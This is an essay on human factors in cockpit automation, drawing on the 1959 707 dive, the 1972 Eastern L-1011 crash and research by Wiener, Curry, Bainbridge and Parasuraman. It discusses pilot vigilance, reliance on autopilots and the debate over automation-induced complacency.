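Albright (2018), in *case study pan am 115*, reproduces long extracts from the official investigation. The 707 was flying from London to Newfoundland on the night of 3 February 1959. The captain had gone back to the cabin and left the copilot in charge. At about 22:00 the copilot used the autopilot to turn to a new heading and watched it for several seconds. Then he began working out times, distances and fuel on a clipboard in his lap. He had his headset on, ready for the 22:05 weather broadcast, and did not look at the instrument panel in front of him.

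The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft rolled gradually into a spiral dive. The copilot noticed only when the aircraft started to shake. The captain struggled back to his seat, levelled the wings and stopped the descent at about 6,000 feet. All 129 people on board survived.

The investigators blamed the copilot's inattention, but the failure was also easy to miss in the cockpit. A red light was supposed to flash when the autopilot disengaged, but its cap was turned to the dimmest setting. The autopilot had also disengaged on the aircraft's previous flight, when the light did not come on at all. That crew lost about 600 feet before recovering.

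In the second case, which ended much worse, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami on 29 December 1972 when the light confirming that the landing gear was safe failed to come on. The crew levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and tried to find the fault. While the captain and first officer struggled to put back the bulb they had taken out, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent. An altitude alert chimed, and a radar controller who saw the descent asked the crew an ambiguous question, but they flew into the ground without realising they had left their altitude. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report. Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida*. The Board, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972*, found that the crew had failed to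 monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes.

Neither accident looks much like a vigilance decrement. The 707's copilot had checked the autopilot only about five minutes before the dive, and the Eastern crew were busy rather than bored. In both cockpits, people stopped watching because something else needed doing, whereas people watching Mackworth's clock had no other task.

### The 1980 argument

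Experts at the time routinely said that people should monitor automatic systems because people are flexible enough to cope with unexpected events, but also that people are poor monitors. Wiener and Curry accepted both statements but questioned many designers' conclusion that more automation would eliminate human error. If a machine takes over the flying, the pilot becomes the monitor, so the system depends on something people do badly.

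They also pointed out that designers make two separate choices. One is how much of the flying to automate, and the other is how much of the monitoring. They drew these as the two axes of a graph, with many possible levels on each. The extremes look like this:

| | Pilot flies | Autopilot flies |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot monitors | Hand flying with few automatic warnings | Automatic landing, with the pilots watching and their hands off the controls |
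| Computer monitors | Hand flying with automatic warnings | Automatic flight with automatic warnings |

They saw high workload and fatigue as the risks of manual operation, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill as the risks of automatic operation. They knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill, but people who trained pilots had noticed the problem. One training manager wrote that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. His airline had doubled part of the training for first officers moving back to an older aircraft.

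A computer that does the monitoring can also miss things and raise false alarms. In 1976 a DC-9 taking off from Denver had a false stall warning, and the pilots abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. Both had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, but they could hardly risk ignoring this one. Two years later another captain continued an approach through three ground proximity warnings, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and overran the far end. Designers also kept adding warnings after each serious accident, until the Boeing 747 had 455.

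Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be especially dangerous. People expect very unreliable equipment to fail and get plenty of practice handling it when it does. Very reliable equipment rarely needs anyone to step in. Moderately reliable equipment works well enough that people trust it, so they are not ready when it fails. Wiener and Curry called this idea plausible and listed it among the questions for research.

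Several of their guidelines concern monitoring directly:

- Designers should make an automatic system's behaviour easy to understand, so that operators can tell when it is going wrong.
- They should prevent workload from peaking too high, because operators put monitoring second to tasks that demand an immediate response.
- Airlines should train and motivate pilots to monitor well, and should evaluate how well they do it.
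- Training should include every kind of alert and many of the combinations in which alerts can occur.

The guideline on workload fits the two accidents best. Both crews had other work that seemed more pressing than watching the instruments.

### What vigilance research could not tell them

Wiener and Curry were careful about how far they applied the laboratory results. Vigilance experiments mostly tested perception, such as whether someone noticed a light, but a pilot often has to reason as well. In their example, an aircraft is 100 miles from its destination and flying at 200 miles an hour, so it will arrive in half an hour. It burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons, but it has only 40. The pilot may see every number and still miss the problem by not doing the calculation.

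Wiener and Curry also thought people were better than machines at some kinds of monitoring. A pilot, for example, is much better than any automatic device at noticing that a colleague is ill or behaving strangely. They thought that when pilots did have trouble monitoring, it was probably because they had to watch many systems while doing other work. Some automatic monitors had been very successful. Crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since the ground proximity warning system came in, although pilots complained about its false alarms.

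So the vigilance research gave Wiener and Curry questions more than numbers. They asked whether people get worse at complex monitoring over time, and whether any decline comes from perception, reasoning or a change of criterion. They also asked whether artificial signals would keep operators alert, and whether extra work would help or hurt. They tested the last question with Faustina in 1984 and found that added tasks improved detection, but only in an ordinary laboratory vigil. An airline can't use a detection rate from such a vigil to predict how often its pilots will miss a disengaged autopilot.

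### Giving the pilot more to do

Wiener went further in *Beyond the Sterile Cockpit* (1985), arguing that the traditional advice to use humans as monitors of automatic devices must be reconsidered. He wanted pilots to take a more active part in controlling the aircraft, with computers to support their decisions. He did not call for a return to manual flying, and he complained that many critics ignored automation's benefits.

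His view of reliability had changed too. In 1980 he and Curry worried about moderately reliable equipment. In *Cockpit Automation*, Wiener (1985) suggested that extremely reliable equipment might be part of the problem, because he doubted that pilots could monitor something so dependable. These claims are compatible if the first is about the danger from the whole system and the second is about the pilot's performance alone. Pilots may be worse at monitoring the most reliable equipment but still be safer with it because it rarely fails.

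Giving pilots a more active role is a reasonable response to boredom, but the kind of activity matters. The copilot of the 707 was busy with a useful job that kept his eyes on a clipboard. A more active role would have helped him only if it had kept his attention on where the aircraft was going.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reached a starker conclusion about industrial control rooms. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. She added that an operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was installed because it decides faster and better.

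Her half-hour limit is stricter than the experiments support, because Mackworth's watchers still detected many signals after that point. Her point about checking a faster computer would hold even if people stayed vigilant and never got tired or bored.

### Testing people with automation that fails

Experimenters began to test these ideas directly in the early 1990s. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks, and catch any faults that a computer missed while monitoring four meters.

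Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The automation always caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) for some people and 9 (56.25 percent) for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Each person did four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working completely.

The researchers expected people with steady automation to form a fixed idea of how well it worked and so stop checking it properly. The results fitted this prediction. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all 11 later blocks people with varying automation caught more of the faults the automation missed. After the fourth block they were detecting over 80 percent of these faults, while detection stayed low among people with steady automation. When the automation failed completely, the people used to steady automation improved but never caught up.

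The signal rate doesn't explain this. The steady groups had either two or seven faults to catch in each block, and the varying groups alternated between two and seven, so the steady groups taken together and the varying groups both averaged four and a half per block.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. When people had several tasks to do, they detected far fewer failures if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. These results suggest that other work competing for people's attention explains the two accidents better than boredom does.

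The experiments don't settle the 1980 guess about moderate reliability. In the 1992 report, people monitored steady automation equally badly whether it caught 56 or 87.5 percent of faults. But with only 24 people divided among four schedules, the experiment was likely to detect only a large difference. It also didn't include equipment that Wiener would have called highly reliable, since an autopilot that missed one fault in eight would be very poor. The researchers suggested that the same effect could occur at 99 percent reliability or more, but they hadn't tested this.

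It also matters whether the guess is about the person or the whole system. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone working without automation catches 75 percent of faults. With automation, the same person checks less and catches only some of the faults the computer misses.

| Computer catches | Person catches, of the rest | Faults missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 75% | 25% |
| 56.25% | 35% | 28% |
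| 87.5% | 35% | 8% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.9% |

Here the least reliable automation is slightly worse than none, because the computer doesn't fully make up for the decline in the person's checking. The most reliable automation has the worst human monitor but by far the fewest missed faults, so automation shouldn't be judged only by how badly people monitor it. The 1980 guess is therefore plausible for a system as a whole, but it depends on how sharply people reduce their checking. The arithmetic counts every fault as equally serious, although a rare fault that leads to a crash may matter more than many harmless ones.

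Real failures are far rarer than two in ten minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the real rate with an experiment in which the automation failed only once per session. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks or if it came late in the session. The late-session misses are closer to a vigilance decrement in supervisory monitoring than anything in the two accidents.

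### Complacency or sensible checking?

Wiener and Curry used the word "complacency" in 1980, but a year later Wiener asked, in the title of a conference paper, whether the term was useful for air safety. He later reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that crews were enthusiastic about the highly automated Boeing 757 but had reservations about safety, and that many pilots feared complacency would affect their performance. NASA's incident reporting system defined complacency as self-satisfaction based on an "unjustified assumption" that all was well.

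That definition makes complacency hard to prove. Someone with three tasks can't watch one panel all the time, and it makes sense to look less often at a panel that rarely needs attention. Suppose a fault lasts 10 seconds, as it did in the 1992 experiment, and a pilot glances at the panel every 20 seconds. The pilot will miss half the faults even if that is the best way to divide attention. A missed fault is evidence of complacency only if the pilot was checking less often than the equipment's real reliability warranted.

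*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate the best pattern of checking for this kind of simulation. In the model, the best pattern did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with steady, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient as their trust grew. The researchers concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

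The 1992 experiment provides some evidence against this. People with varying automation caught many more faults than the others, yet did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. If the others had been neglecting the meters to do better at those tasks, they should have had higher scores on them, although a small benefit would have been hard to detect with so few people.

Parasuraman and Manzey defended the idea of complacency in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They attributed it to how people divide their attention, which brings them fairly close to their critics. The two sides still disagree about whether people divide it badly. To settle this, experimenters need to measure not only detection rates but also where people look and how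 much their other tasks would suffer if they checked the automation more often.

The answer affects what an airline should do. If pilots are checking too little, training might help. If they are already dividing their attention well, telling them to watch the autopilot more closely will make them neglect something else, and a clearer warning would be better. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object more generally to treating people as components of a system. Their objection applies to much of this dispute, which is about whether the pilot is a faulty sensor or a good one.

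### The record in airline service

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) reviewed the record of highly automated two-pilot aircraft for NASA, after airlines had been flying them for ten years. He found no evidence that flying had become less safe, and some that it had become safer. This is evidence against the claim that automation had made airliners more dangerous overall. But it is weak evidence of how well pilots were monitoring, because better equipment can reduce accidents even while pilots become worse at catching the failures that remain.

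Billings did find accidents that fitted Wiener's worries. Incident reports suggested that pilots had come to rely on some warnings as their main check, although designers meant them only as a backup. Wiener and Curry had asked in 1980 when this would happen and whether it was safe. In accidents involving a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, the crews apparently did not make the required check before takeoff that the aircraft was set up correctly, and the automatic systems that should have warned them failed.
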